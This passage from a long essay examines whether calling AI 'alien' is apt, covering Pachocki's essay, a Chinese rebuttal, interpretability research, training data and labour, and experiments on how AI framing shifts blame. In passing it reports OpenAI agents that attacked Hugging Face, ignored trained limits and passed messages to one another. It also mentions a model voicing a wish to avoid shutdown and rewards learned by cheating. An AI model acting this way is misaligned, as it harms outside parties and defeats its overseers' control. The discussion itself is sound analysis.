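OpenAI published *An Alien Mind*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on 6 September 2026, about a week after Patel's essay. Pachocki (2026) uses "alien" only in the title and once near the end, where he warns of "an alien intellect exceeding our own". The argument in between would pass McDermott's renaming test. Even so, Fortune (2026) reported that Pachocki thought AI was best understood as "something akin to an alien lifeform", which he never wrote. One reporter's paraphrase proves little about readers in general, but the title made it easy to misread the essay in the way critics worry about.

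Pachocki writes that AI is "grown more than designed". He means that a model mostly results from one simple optimisation step, repeated an enormous number of times. He describes OpenAI's big training runs as experiments and says "we are sometimes surprised by their results". He compares the study of models to neuroscience. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside a model, but "its overall action evades a description we can fully understand".

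The comparison with the brain is apt in one respect, since knowing everything about the parts doesn't automatically explain what the whole will do. But it understates what AI researchers can do. They can record every number in a model while it runs, feed it the same input a thousand times, and switch off any component and then restore it. Neuroscientists can't do all of this with a person, and they didn't build the brain or decide what it should learn.

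Pachocki then argues that, because machine intelligence arises so differently from human intelligence, people "cannot assume it adheres to human principles by default". This is a claim about the burden of proof. A different origin removes one reason to expect human values in a model, but it doesn't show that they are missing, and a model trained on human writing has had many opportunities to learn them. One of the alignment methods Pachocki describes relies on this by steering the model towards the parts of its training material that show better behaviour.

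His evidence is that the agents that attacked Hugging Face kept to one limit from their training, never trying to trick human beings into helping them, but ignored other limits that OpenAI believed it had taught them in other settings. So training had instilled a principle that held in one situation and failed in another, and nobody at OpenAI had predicted where it would fail. A critic could answer that people are inconsistent too, and that an employee who would never lie to a customer may still pad an expense claim. But people have years of practice at guessing when a colleague will abandon a principle, and OpenAI has had little practice at guessing this about its models.

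If Pachocki uses wishful mnemonics, they are mostly in his hopeful passages. He titles a section "Teaching machines to love" and says that an aligned AI should have "love for humanity". He uses "love" for what OpenAI would like its training to produce, and McDermott would have asked what was left after someone replaced the word.

### The gardener and the engineer

*我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), roughly "We must not let Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes scare us", appeared in Chinese three days later as a direct rebuttal. Huxiu, a business and technology site, reposted it from an account on the messaging service WeChat. It argues that the word "grown" quietly turns an engineer into a gardener, who only waters the plant while nature supplies the seed and the weather, so nature takes part of the blame for the result. It counters that people write the loss function (the rule for calculating the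 penalty), filter the data, choose the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), approve the budget, and decide when training stops and when the model goes on sale.

The training rule shows how much of this is right. In its simplest form, the optimiser repeats

w ← w − η∇L(w)

where w is the list of all the model's weights and L(w) is the average penalty those weights produce on the training data. The symbol ∇L(w) stands for the direction in which the penalty rises fastest, and η is a small number that sets the size of each step. People choose the data, L, η and the number of repetitions. Nobody chooses the final w, although w determines what the model does. Huxiu describes training as a process whose every step humans define, which is correct about the rule and wrong if it means that humans define the outcome of each step. The author more or less concedes this by saying that what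 people don't understand is the representations in the middle of the network.

The rebuttal also accuses Pachocki of confusing "unexplained" with "uncontrollable". Nobody can trace every cause of a financial crisis, it argues, yet nobody concludes that markets have escaped human control and that the stock exchanges should close. The distinction is sound, but markets are an awkward example. Governments regulate banks and suspend trading in a panic precisely because they can't predict crises. An off switch gives control only to somebody who knows when to press it, and OpenAI, which had one throughout July, learned about the attack on Hugging Face too late to use it.

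In places the author attacks a claim Pachocki didn't make. In one long passage, the author uses Kant to argue that something can't both act on our world and be unknowable in principle. But Pachocki says only that researchers lack a satisfactory theory of how models will generalise, and that they probably won't get one soon without more powerful AI. That is close to the author's own view, that scientists should provide an explanation and haven't yet done so.

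The author has a stake and is open about it. He or she calls a worldwide slowdown an "asymmetric brake" that would keep the countries behind from ever catching up with the leaders, and urges China to keep its own pace. OpenAI's chief scientist has a stake too, since the shared safety standards he asks for would also bind OpenAI's rivals. Neither interest bears on whether people choose loss functions.

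### What people choose and what training settles

Pachocki's essay offers several examples for the author's list of human decisions. He says that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but has given priority to automating AI research. He also says that when OpenAI released o1-preview, it chose to hide the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before an answer. He explains that training that rewarded tidy-looking reasoning might teach models to hide bad intentions. OpenAI also wanted to stop competitors from training their own models on the text. Some of the mystery surrounding these models therefore results from company policy. The rebuttal's author remarked that from that day outsiders could no longer see what the model was thinking.

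| What people decide | What training settles without anyone choosing it |
|---|---|
| Which texts and practice tasks go into the training data | Which distinctions the model draws from them, and how it represents those distinctions |
| What counts as a good answer, and what earns a reward | Which of the many ways to earn that reward the model learns, including cheating |
| Which skills to improve first | How far a skill or a scruple carries over from one setting to another |
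| Which tools and permissions an agent gets | What the agent does with them in a situation that training didn't cover |
| Whether outsiders can read the reasoning text | How closely that text matches the calculation behind the answer |
| When to stop training, and whether to release the model | Nothing: this is entirely a human decision |

The word "grown" describes the right-hand column and "designed" describes the left. Each writer is accurate about one column but tends to apply the same word to both. People can also move an item from right to left. Nobody at OpenAI chose that its agents would leave one another messages, but once staff had seen the messages, letting the tests continue was a choice.

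### How much can researchers read?

The rebuttal recommends opening the machine. It retells a story from the *Liezi*, a Chinese classic, in which the craftsman Yan Shi presents King Mu with a puppet that sings and dances. When the puppet winks at the royal concubines, the king wants Yan Shi dead. Yan Shi saves himself by taking the puppet apart to show that it is only leather, wood, glue and lacquer. With a language model, this is the easy step, since anyone can download an open model and see that it consists of numbers. In the original story, the king then removes the puppet's heart and finds that it can no longer speak. That is closer to interpretability research, in which scientists alter part of a model and see how its behaviour changes.

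One of the most detailed examples is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. They studied a small commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, by training a second network to imitate its internal calculations. The second network uses "features", many of which become active for something a person can name. They then traced which features had led to a particular answer. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". To check this, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California instead, and the model answered "Sacramento".

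The researchers also examined how the model added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the answer, while another computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the one.

In 2020, Campolo and Crawford doubted whether the features that matter mathematically to a network would mean anything to people. In the Dallas case the features did, and the researchers showed this by correctly predicting what would happen when they changed them. But Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, mostly short ones on a small model. Campolo and Crawford's other doubt also remains. Researchers produce most such explanations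 after the fact, so they can explain why a model said "Austin" without being able to predict what a large number of agents will do next week.

### Predicting a system by its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the use of mental language in cases like this, where the full explanation is missing or too long to use. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, you use its material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, you assume it will do what it was built for, as people do with alarm clocks. From the intentional stance, you treat it as an agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. Someone playing against a chess program can't calculate its electrical states and has probably never read its code, but can predict quite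 well that it will protect its queen.

Dennett thought that being reliably predictable in this way was all there is to having beliefs. You can use the method without accepting that view, and then "the program wants to protect its queen" is a claim about what moves to expect and doesn't imply any feeling or inner life.

This also means we can test mental language by checking whether it fits what a system does. Saying that OpenAI's agents expected a check on their transcripts passes this test, because it fits their behavior. The Texas teacher who took ChatGPT's word about his students' essays also used the intentional stance, but in his case it didn't work.

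"Alien" does less well on this test than "expected". The intentional stance predicts what a system will do by attributing particular beliefs and wants to it, whereas someone who calls a mind alien warns that the usual ones may not apply and often offers no others. That is a useful caution, and Pachocki uses it as one, but it provides almost no basis for prediction, because a creature with unknown goals might do anything. Descriptions that make a system sound more alien therefore give people less help in preparing for what it will do.

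Critics can also reply that readers forget the "as if". Baria and Cross quote a warning from 1984 that metaphors are most dangerous when people forget that they are metaphors, and Weizenbaum's secretary shows how easily that happens. Dennett shared the worry. In a 2023 article for *The Atlantic*, he called for a ban on "counterfeit people", meaning AI systems that pass as human. Although he had spent decades defending talk of what chess machines want, he thought it was dangerous to trick the public into seeing a machine as a person.

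### Can a system be both statistical and strange?

Campolo and Crawford themselves describe a statistical system making a mistake that no person would make, though nothing about the mistake is magical. Researchers took a picture of a panda that an image-recognition program had classified correctly and added a pattern too faint for people to notice. The program then identified the panda as a gibbon, with high confidence. The researchers' explanation was entirely mathematical. The program's response adds up thousands of tiny changes, and they had chosen each change to push the total in the same direction. Haiku's way of adding 36 and 59 is a milder example. Every step is simple arithmetic, but few people would do the sum that way.

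Calling a model "only statistics" therefore doesn't rebut the claim that its behaviour is strange, just as calling an octopus "only chemistry" wouldn't rebut the claim that the octopus is strange. It is a good reply to a writer who concludes that the model is beyond explanation because it is strange.

Accurate words can also mislead. Baria and Cross observe that a gun is literally a hole-puncher, but that an institution which campaigned under that slogan would have a problem if people began using rifles to punch holes in their documents. They were criticising the comparison between brains and computers, but "statistical" can mislead in the same way. A spam filter and the agents that broke into Hugging Face are both statistical systems, and a security team told only that would have no reason to guard against one more carefully than the other.

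## How much of an AI system is human writing and human labour?

The statistics in a language model mostly describe what people have written, and critics say that calling the model "alien" hides those people. Anyone can check this by looking at what goes into a model, which is partly text and partly paid work.

### What is in the text?

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Roughly 60% of them came from a filtered copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and another 22% from pages that Reddit users had linked to. Two collections of books, which OpenAI called Books1 and Books2, supplied about 16%, and Wikipedia supplied 3%. OpenAI didn't say which books were in the collections. About 93% of the words were English, so the training data was narrower than the "whole of human culture" that Harari and his co-authors imagined AI consuming.

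Developers have since used far more text and disclosed less about it. In 2024, Meta reported training its Llama 3 models on over 15 trillion tokens, fifty times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. At three quarters of a word per token, reading it all nonstop at 250 words a minute would take about 85,000 years.

Web text has authors too. In 2023 *The Washington Post* examined C4, a cleaned-up portion of Common Crawl that Google and Meta had both used for training, and ranked its 15 million websites by how much text each supplied. Google's patent database came first and Wikipedia second. The list also included half a million personal blogs and a notorious market for pirated e-books, and the copyright symbol appeared more than 200 million times. A chatbot's fluency therefore comes partly from the writing of patent lawyers, unpaid encyclopaedia editors, reporters and hobbyists.

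### What did the authors receive?

A lawsuit has put a figure on what some book writers get from an AI company. Three authors sued Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026), the federal judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that using books to train Claude was fair use, a kind of copying that US law allows without permission. He also accepted that Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, stripped off the bindings and scanned the pages. But he did not excuse the company for downloading millions more from pirate libraries. Anthropic settled that part of the case for $1.5 billion, and another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

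The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) gives 482,460 works and an estimated payment of about $3,000 for each:

482,460 × $3,000 ≈ $1.447 billion

That is close to the size of the fund. Legal fees and other costs reduce the amount left for authors, but rights holders had claimed only 440,490 of the works by April 2026, which increases the share for each claimed work. The novelist Courtney Milan calculated that about $122 million in deductions leaves $1.378 billion, or $3,127 per claimed work, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reprinted the calculation.

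The money began to arrive in late November 2026. The official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, had announced a first instalment of about 70% of each award, and Milan put it at around $2,200 a work, as Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores tras demanda* (2026) reports. That fits her estimate of the total. The rest should follow early in 2027. Many authors will keep only part of it, because publishers and co-authors can claim a share. Vigdor, in *Authors wrangle with publishers over $1.9 billion Anthropic AI settlement*, describes writers who accuse their publishers of trying to squeeze them out of a percentage. (The larger figure in his title is in Singapore dollars.)

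Anthropic's settlement with authors resolves a dispute over how the company obtained copies of their books, and the money is not payment for training Claude. According to Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a statement by one of the authors' law firms, the agreement gives Anthropic no licence for future training. The Los Angeles Times refers to pirated books that Anthropic "used to train its AI", but Anthropic certified that it had used nothing from the two pirate libraries in any commercial model. An author can therefore get a share of $3,000 for a pirated file that was never used in a commercial model, but nothing for the training use of a novel that Anthropic bought and scanned.

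The settlement also leaves out most of the people who wrote the training text. Alsup put the number of pirated copies at over seven million, some of them duplicates. A book qualified only if it had a standard catalogue number and somebody had registered it with the US Copyright Office in time, and the court overruled objections from authors who hadn't registered. Bloggers and Wikipedia editors were not part of the case. At the settlement's rate per book, counting every 100,000 words as a book, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would cost about $340 billion. By comparison, Anthropic raised about $93.5 billion by selling shares to the public, according to Infobae. No court has proposed such a rule, and few web pages would earn a novel's rate, but the estimate gives some idea of how much writing AI companies use without paying for it.

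### Who does the labelling?

Paid workers help turn a model that only continues documents into an assistant. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT described in 2022, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers and rank the model's attempts. Labellers preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. By their ratings, training on some tens of thousands of examples improved the answers more than making the model a hundred times larger.

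In the same year, Adrienne Williams, Milagros Miceli and Timnit Gebru published "The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence" in the magazine *Noema*. They argued that stories about thinking machines, such as a Google engineer's claim that a chatbot was sentient, distract the public from the millions of underpaid people who label data and moderate content. They wanted AI ethicists to support those workers' attempts to organise.

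The best-known case of human labour behind an AI system comes from Billy Perrigo's investigation for *Time* in January 2023. OpenAI had hired an outsourcing firm, Sama, whose workers in Kenya read and labelled descriptions of child abuse, torture and suicide so that OpenAI could train a filter to detect such material. The contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour for Sama, whose workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama said the rate also had to cover other costs, including managers and infrastructure. Workers told Perrigo that the material had caused them lasting mental harm.

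Secrecy hides data labellers more than any metaphor does. Josh Dzieza reported for *The Verge* and *New York* magazine in June 2023 that labellers for one platform worked on projects with names like Crab Generation and Pillbox Bratwurst, and often did not know which company they were working for. Like "alien", the critics' own phrase "stochastic parrot" leaves out the labellers.

Developers have since turned towards experts, because a model that already writes competent prose learns little from being trained on which of two paragraphs is nicer. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI laid off about 500 general labellers while announcing that it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. A month later Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI companies, reportedly had more than 30,000 of them, earning an average of over $85 an hour, more than forty times the highest wage at Sama.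 But that average doesn't account for how many hours a contractor gets, and lower-paid work continues. *The Guardian* found in September 2025 that some American contractors who rated the answers of Google's AI earned about $16 an hour and worked to shrinking time limits.

Experts often write marking schemes instead of answers. For HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in May 2025, 262 physicians helped to write criteria for judging replies to 5,000 medical conversations. Each criterion is worth some number of points, which can be negative, and another model decides which criteria a reply meets. The score for a reply is

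points earned ÷ maximum possible points

Once doctors have set the criteria, software can grade a million replies without consulting them again. A developer can also use the scores as rewards in training. Someone watching the training run would see one machine grading another, although the standard came from doctors.

### Collaboration, culture and older monsters

Some critics have proposed other ways to describe AI than as an alien. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, described a large model as a form of social collaboration in "There Is No A.I.", an essay published in *The New Yorker* in April 2023. On his account, the program combines things that many people made. Lanier wants the people whose work mattered most to a result to get credit and perhaps money, an idea he calls "data dignity". If someone asked for an animated film of their children in a world of talking cats painted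 in oils, the program would identify the painters, cat portraitists and writers whose work mattered most to the film.

Researchers can already do some of the tracing. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used influence functions, which estimate how much an answer would have changed if a given passage had counted for slightly more in training. For a passage z, the estimate is

influence ≈ −∇f(w)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, w)

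Here w and L are again the weights and the training penalty, and f measures how likely the model is to give the answer. H is a matrix that records how sharply the total penalty curves as the weights change. One of the answers studied came from a model that, when told it would be shut down, said it would rather go on existing. In a version with 52 billion weights, the most influential training passages had related themes, such as survival and machines in fiction. In a much smaller version, they mostly just shared words with the exchange. This suggests that what looks like the wish of a strange new mind may come largely from human writing.

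In the same study, however, Grosse and colleagues found that influence was usually spread over a great many passages. This could make Lanier's payments difficult, because there may be nobody in particular to pay if thousands of people each contributed a tiny part of an answer.

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) extend the idea of collaboration by classing these models with two older kinds of invention. Cultural technologies, such as writing and print, let people use what others have learned. Social technologies, such as markets and bureaucracies, condense what many people know and want, so that strangers can coordinate. The price of bread, for example, sums up harvests and fuel in one number, so the buyer needn't know anything about either. Such a summary is "lossy", because nobody can work out the harvest from the price. On this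 view, a language model is a lossy summary of human text that people can question and rearrange, and someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants.

This theory accounts for the people left out when AI is called alien. It also predicts that people with unusual problems will get worse answers, because a summary tuned to be right on average will do worst in rare situations. Finally, it identifies a conflict of interest that existed long before AI, between producers of information, who want a good price for it, and distributors, who want it cheap.

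But the paper goes too far in saying that large models "simply sample and generate text and images". Shalizi (2025) likewise called language models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". Retrieval is a poor description of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Farrell and Shalizi's later suggestion that agents act out roles from human stories fits them better, because it explains what they do as well as what they write.

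In a June 2023 essay for *The Economist*, Farrell and Shalizi replied to the shoggoth meme that people have lived among shoggoths for centuries and call them the market, bureaucracy and even electoral democracy. They develop the comparison in *AI as social technology* (2026), where they argue that these systems have no intentions, although people often talk as if they did, and that they "regularly appear monstrous" to anyone who fares badly under them.

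One of their examples is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners bought from farmers, then mixed good grain with worse until the mixture only just qualified for a better grade. Farmers felt somebody was stealing from them but had trouble explaining how, because the trick depended on technical categories. A person whom an AI system misjudges may have the same trouble explaining what went wrong.

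This is the most useful of the replacements, but anyone who uses it concedes a lot to the people it is meant to answer. A market is made entirely of human choices, yet it can ruin a town that no one in the market wanted to harm. Being made of human choices evidently doesn't guarantee that the result will reflect concern for people. Risk-focused researchers could accept everything Farrell and Shalizi write about grain and say it describes exactly what worries them.

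Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, goes further than either of them in claiming AI as human. The Stranger's *AI is not an other AI is us* (2023) reports his view that AI "is exactly us". He has argued that people see AI as alien because they already alienate one another. The word's history gives him some support, since American immigration law still calls foreigners aliens. His argument may explain why people use the word too readily, but it can't show that the word is wrong for AI. Foreigners, unlike programs, have human bodies, were once children and need sleep, just like the people who call them alien.

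Agüera y Arcas's 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?* says that AI is "real" intelligence, as the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?* notes. Farrell and colleagues look at the same human material but deny that large models are intelligent agents. Both sides accept that the material is human, so that fact can't settle which is right.

### What human ingredients leave open

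In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) defend the view that language models, like libraries, pass on what people have written, but they find that new names for new things are hard for this view to explain. A photocopy means something because the person who wrote the original meant something. They argue that much of a model's new text can borrow its meaning from human writing in a similar way, even when the exact sentences are new. But suppose an agent writes a program, names it Brindle and tells another agent to run Brindle. No earlier writer used the name for that program, so it isn't clear whose meaning the agent has borrowed. The case would be easy to explain if the agent had beliefs and intentions in some limited sense. Whether it does depends partly on whether one accepts Dennett's view of what beliefs are.

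Training can also take a model beyond human examples. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, which learned to reason through problems without first studying worked solutions written for the purpose. For each problem the model produced a group of answers, and software checked whether they were right. The training program then compared the reward r for each answer with the rewards for its group:

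A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

The training made answers that scored above their group's average (those with a positive A) more likely and the others less likely. If 4 answers out of 16 are right and earn one point each, every right answer gets an A of about +1.73 and every wrong one about −0.58. During this training, the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

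When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with automated rewards, the model's reasoning became hard to read and mixed languages. For the model it released as R1, DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language, which it found slightly reduced performance. R1's reasoning therefore looked more human partly because DeepSeek had made it so, which is fair evidence that automated rewards can move a model away from human habits. But R1-Zero's base model had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, largely from the web.

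Some developers also use models to write training text. Microsoft reported in December 2024 that other models had written 40% of the main training mixture for its phi-4 model, and that another 15% was web text reworded by models. People had therefore written less than half of the mixture directly. The human share can seem close to the whole if one also counts text whose patterns came from human writing, because the models that produced the rest had learned from such writing, and Microsoft started many of the model-written pieces from passages in books, web pages and code.

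In experiments, models have deteriorated when human text was removed from their training altogether. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that when they trained each generation of a model on the output of the one before, rare material disappeared first and later generations produced nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that keeping the original human text and adding the generated text to it avoided the collapse. DeepSeek's method avoids the problem in another way, because checking an answer adds information the model didn't already have. This works best where software can verify an answer, as in mathematics and programming, and less well for tasks such as advising a grieving friend.

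Sama's workers read descriptions of torture for $2 an hour or less, and what they should have earned doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT is an alien mind or a lossy summary of the web. More automation wouldn't answer their complaint. Authors could at least sue over copyright, but data workers usually sign away any rights in what they produce, so a company can go on using their judgements long after it stops paying them.

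## Does describing AI as an independent actor move blame away from companies?

Writers and data workers lose credit when an AI system seems to have made itself. Critics say companies benefit from this impression when something goes wrong, because the public blames the system instead of its maker. Seth and Olson made a similar complaint about Patel's essay on "agent civilizations", but neither measured how readers divided the blame. Psychologists can measure this by describing an AI system to some people as a tool and to others as an actor, then comparing how much each group blames the humans involved.

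### How a description might move blame

The sentence "the AI deleted the files" leaves out whoever built the AI and whoever gave it access to the files. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a "subtle shift in the locus of control" when people say an AI decided something. For example, after a self-driving car crashes, people may discuss the car's poor judgement when they should be discussing the developers, the company or the operators. The review adds that researchers still need controlled studies to find out how much such language matters.

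Wording may also change what people think the system is. Someone who believes a machine can plan or feel may be more willing to blame it. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) cites a study by Gill, whose participants thought it more acceptable for a self-driving car to harm a pedestrian than for a person driving an ordinary car to do so. They thought this because they held the self-driving car itself responsible.

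The writer Dan Davies uses "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which nobody can trace a decision to a person who must answer for it. In September 2026 The Contrarian, an American political news site, called superintelligent AI "the ultimate accountability sink". It argued that discussion of what AI might decide to do displaces discussion of what its makers are doing. Its example was July's attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had called a "warning shot". According to the article, OpenAI had in effect fired a weapon, but talked as if it had discovered a mysterious creature and needed more resources to restrain it.

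The comparison with a weapon is partly right. OpenAI did switch off safeguards, which the article likens to a safety lock, but nobody there aimed the agents at Hugging Face. The article also uses the kind of language it criticizes. It describes the pursuit of profit as an artificial intelligence called Maximize Shareholder Value, or "Max", that has taken on a life of its own. It then calls on lawmakers to hold the creators of such systems accountable. If readers can accept both ideas, calling a system an agent need not stop them from blaming its makers.

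In 2022, after the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, The Nation called such claims an "escape hatch from corporate responsibility". But Google suspended Lemoine, which suggests that it didn't find his claim useful. The article's examples of harmful systems, such as those that decide who gets hired or receives benefits, don't depend on claims of sentience, since an official can say "the computer rejected your application" about even simple software.

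The anthropologist Madeleine Elish worries about the wrong person being blamed. She calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Epstein and colleagues give the example of a passenger who shouts at an airline employee about a flight the employee had no part in cancelling. An AI company could benefit in the same way if the public blamed the person using its system.

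These ideas lead to different predictions. An accountability sink should reduce blame on the company without increasing it for anyone else, while a moral crumple zone should increase blame on the user or operator.

### ImageBrush and SARA

Epstein and colleagues used the example of *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait that Christie's sold for $432,500 in October 2018 after announcing that it was "not the product of a human mind". But Obvious, the Paris collective that kept all the money, had chosen and printed the picture, apparently after making small changes to code that a 19-year-old programmer, Robbie Barrat, had put online.

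The researchers invented a similar story. Alice, an artist, produces a picture by adding a ghost to a news photograph. The ghost is a composite of photographs that thousands of people uploaded to a website. Timmy wrote the software, and Casey, a curator, takes the picture to auction. The picture either sells for $400,000 or brings a $400,000 copyright fine. Participants rated the responsibility of each person and of the software from 1 to 7, then divided the money or the fine among the people.

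In the first experiment, 127 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, read about software called ELIZA and rated how smart it was and how much it felt, anticipated and planned what it was doing. Those who gave it above-median scores rated its responsibility at 4.75 on average, compared with 3.03 among the rest. They also held Timmy, its maker, and the people who had uploaded photographs more responsible. Both groups held Alice about equally responsible. People who blamed the software more therefore also tended to blame its maker more, though some participants may have given high ratings to everything.

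A second experiment, with 320 people, tested the wording itself. Half the story's versions called the software ImageBrush, a tool that "executes simple commands based on what the artist tells it to do". In the others it was SARA, a neural network that came up with the pictures itself, "with minor help from an artist collaborator". Epstein and colleagues report a test statistic, t, for each comparison. With N participants in two groups of roughly equal size, it gives the approximate size of the effect:

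d ≈ 2t / √N

Here d is the gap between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. Psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| | Responsibility when the software is an agent | Share of the money or fine |
|---|---|---|
| The software | Higher (d ≈ 0.29) | None, since only people could receive a share |
| Alice, who used it | Lower (d ≈ 0.38) | Lower (d ≈ 0.60) |
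| Timmy, who wrote it | Higher (d ≈ 0.35) | Higher (d ≈ 0.49) |
| Casey, the curator | No clear change | No clear change |
| People who uploaded photographs | No clear change | No clear change |

The agent wording moved responsibility from the person using the software to the software and its maker. This counts against the expectation that such wording protects all the humans involved. The overall order stayed the same, with Alice first, then Casey, then Timmy. The people who had uploaded photographs, the closest equivalent to the people who write a language model's training text, came last under both wordings.

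Ziv Epstein drew a more worrying conclusion in the MIT Sloan press release *Study finds that humanizing artificial intelligence impacts credit and blame* (2020). He warned that describing AI as human "may prevent the public from holding individuals responsible for their actions". His experiment supports the warning for Alice but not for Timmy. In July, OpenAI was in both their positions because it had built the agents and was running them, so we can't predict from the experiment whether it would receive more blame or less.

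The two stories also differ in what the software does. Alice plans the picture when she uses ImageBrush, whereas SARA does most of the planning itself. A participant who gave Alice less credit when she used SARA may have been responding correctly to that difference. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of humanlike language from the effect of what the software does.

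Language plainer than "alien" or "colleague" may be enough to shift some responsibility. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) compared car warning systems and found that people divided responsibility between the driver and the system when it was powered by AI, but not when it was purely mechanical, even though the AI was an instrument that warned the driver.

### An AI that robs banks

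*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments in which British and American participants read about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. One experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself. Participants rated blame from 0 to 100. When the user ordered the hacking, they gave the user 87 and the AI 47. When the user only asked the AI to generate money and the AI chose to hack, they gave the user 50 and the AI 74.

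Some participants read about an AI that set its own goal of gathering money to increase its influence over society. Of all the AIs in these experiments, this one is closest to the independent actor Harari describes. Yet participants gave the AI a blame rating of 73 and the user 49, almost exactly the same as when the AI had only picked the method.

These shifts are larger than those between ImageBrush and SARA, but they also come from changes in what happened. A user who orders a bank robbery deserves more blame than one who doesn't. The AI also received less blame than a person did for the same choice. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, a person who chose to hack accounts after an AI had asked for money received a blame rating of about 94, twenty points more than the AI had received.

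In the experiment most directly relevant to companies, 160 participants read about an AI that hacked, and their judgments covered its developer. In one case, a malicious user ordered the hacking, and the developer had released the AI to beat competitors despite learning from its own tests that it could attack banks. In the other, the AI chose to hack, and the developer had skipped the tests. Participants judged the developer about equally in both cases. If an AI's independence protected its maker, they should have judged the developer less harshly when the AI chose the crime, so the result doesn't support the critics. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the developer's conduct also differed between the cases, and participants may have shifted some of the blame to the malicious user.

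Carro and Lagnado also compared these ratings with those from the earlier story, in which no developer appeared. Adding the developer hardly changed how people judged the AI, but it lowered their ratings of the user, especially a user who had only asked for money. A news report that leaves out the company may therefore lead readers to judge users too harshly, as well as the company too leniently.

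In their final experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out. Participants gave a user who had only asked for money a blame rating of 28, compared with 50 when the story described the AI as a single system. Critics of alien framing often want writers to explain what a system consists of, but this result suggests that a more technical explanation can also reduce the blame placed on people. However, the ratings are for users, not companies, and they come from separate experiments with different participants.

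Using AI can also increase the blame a person receives. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024) describes an experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. British participants blamed people more for harmful content when those people had used a language model to make it. Blame did not differ significantly between people who used a standard model and people who used one trained on their own earlier work, with a partial exception in China.

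### Jurors who can't blame the AI

Carro and Lagnado's participants rated each party separately, so they could blame the AI without blaming the others any less. When jurors divide fault into percentages, any share they give the AI leaves less for the other parties. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm, such as an AI system that deleted a business's data. Each juror judged two cases and divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that had deployed the AI, and the AI. Of the 190 who passed the researchers' checks on both cases, 36% gave the AI some of the fault at least once.

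Critics fear reasoning like that of one juror, who gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the data and declined to blame the company separately, "since it wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another juror gave the AI 35% for the same deletion but pointed out that the AI could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to. Jurors blamed the AI in 37% to 40% of judgements on the two cases in which the company had helped to cause the harm, and in 10% to 16% on the two in which it hadn't. One might expect the opposite if people mainly used the AI as a substitute for the company, although the cases differed in other ways.

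Next, the researchers told the jurors that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again without it. Three jurors had started with the same division: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One of them handed the AI's whole share to the company, which then had 55%. Another scaled up everybody's share in proportion, which gave the company

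40 × 100 / (100 − 15) ≈ 47%

The remaining juror cut the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

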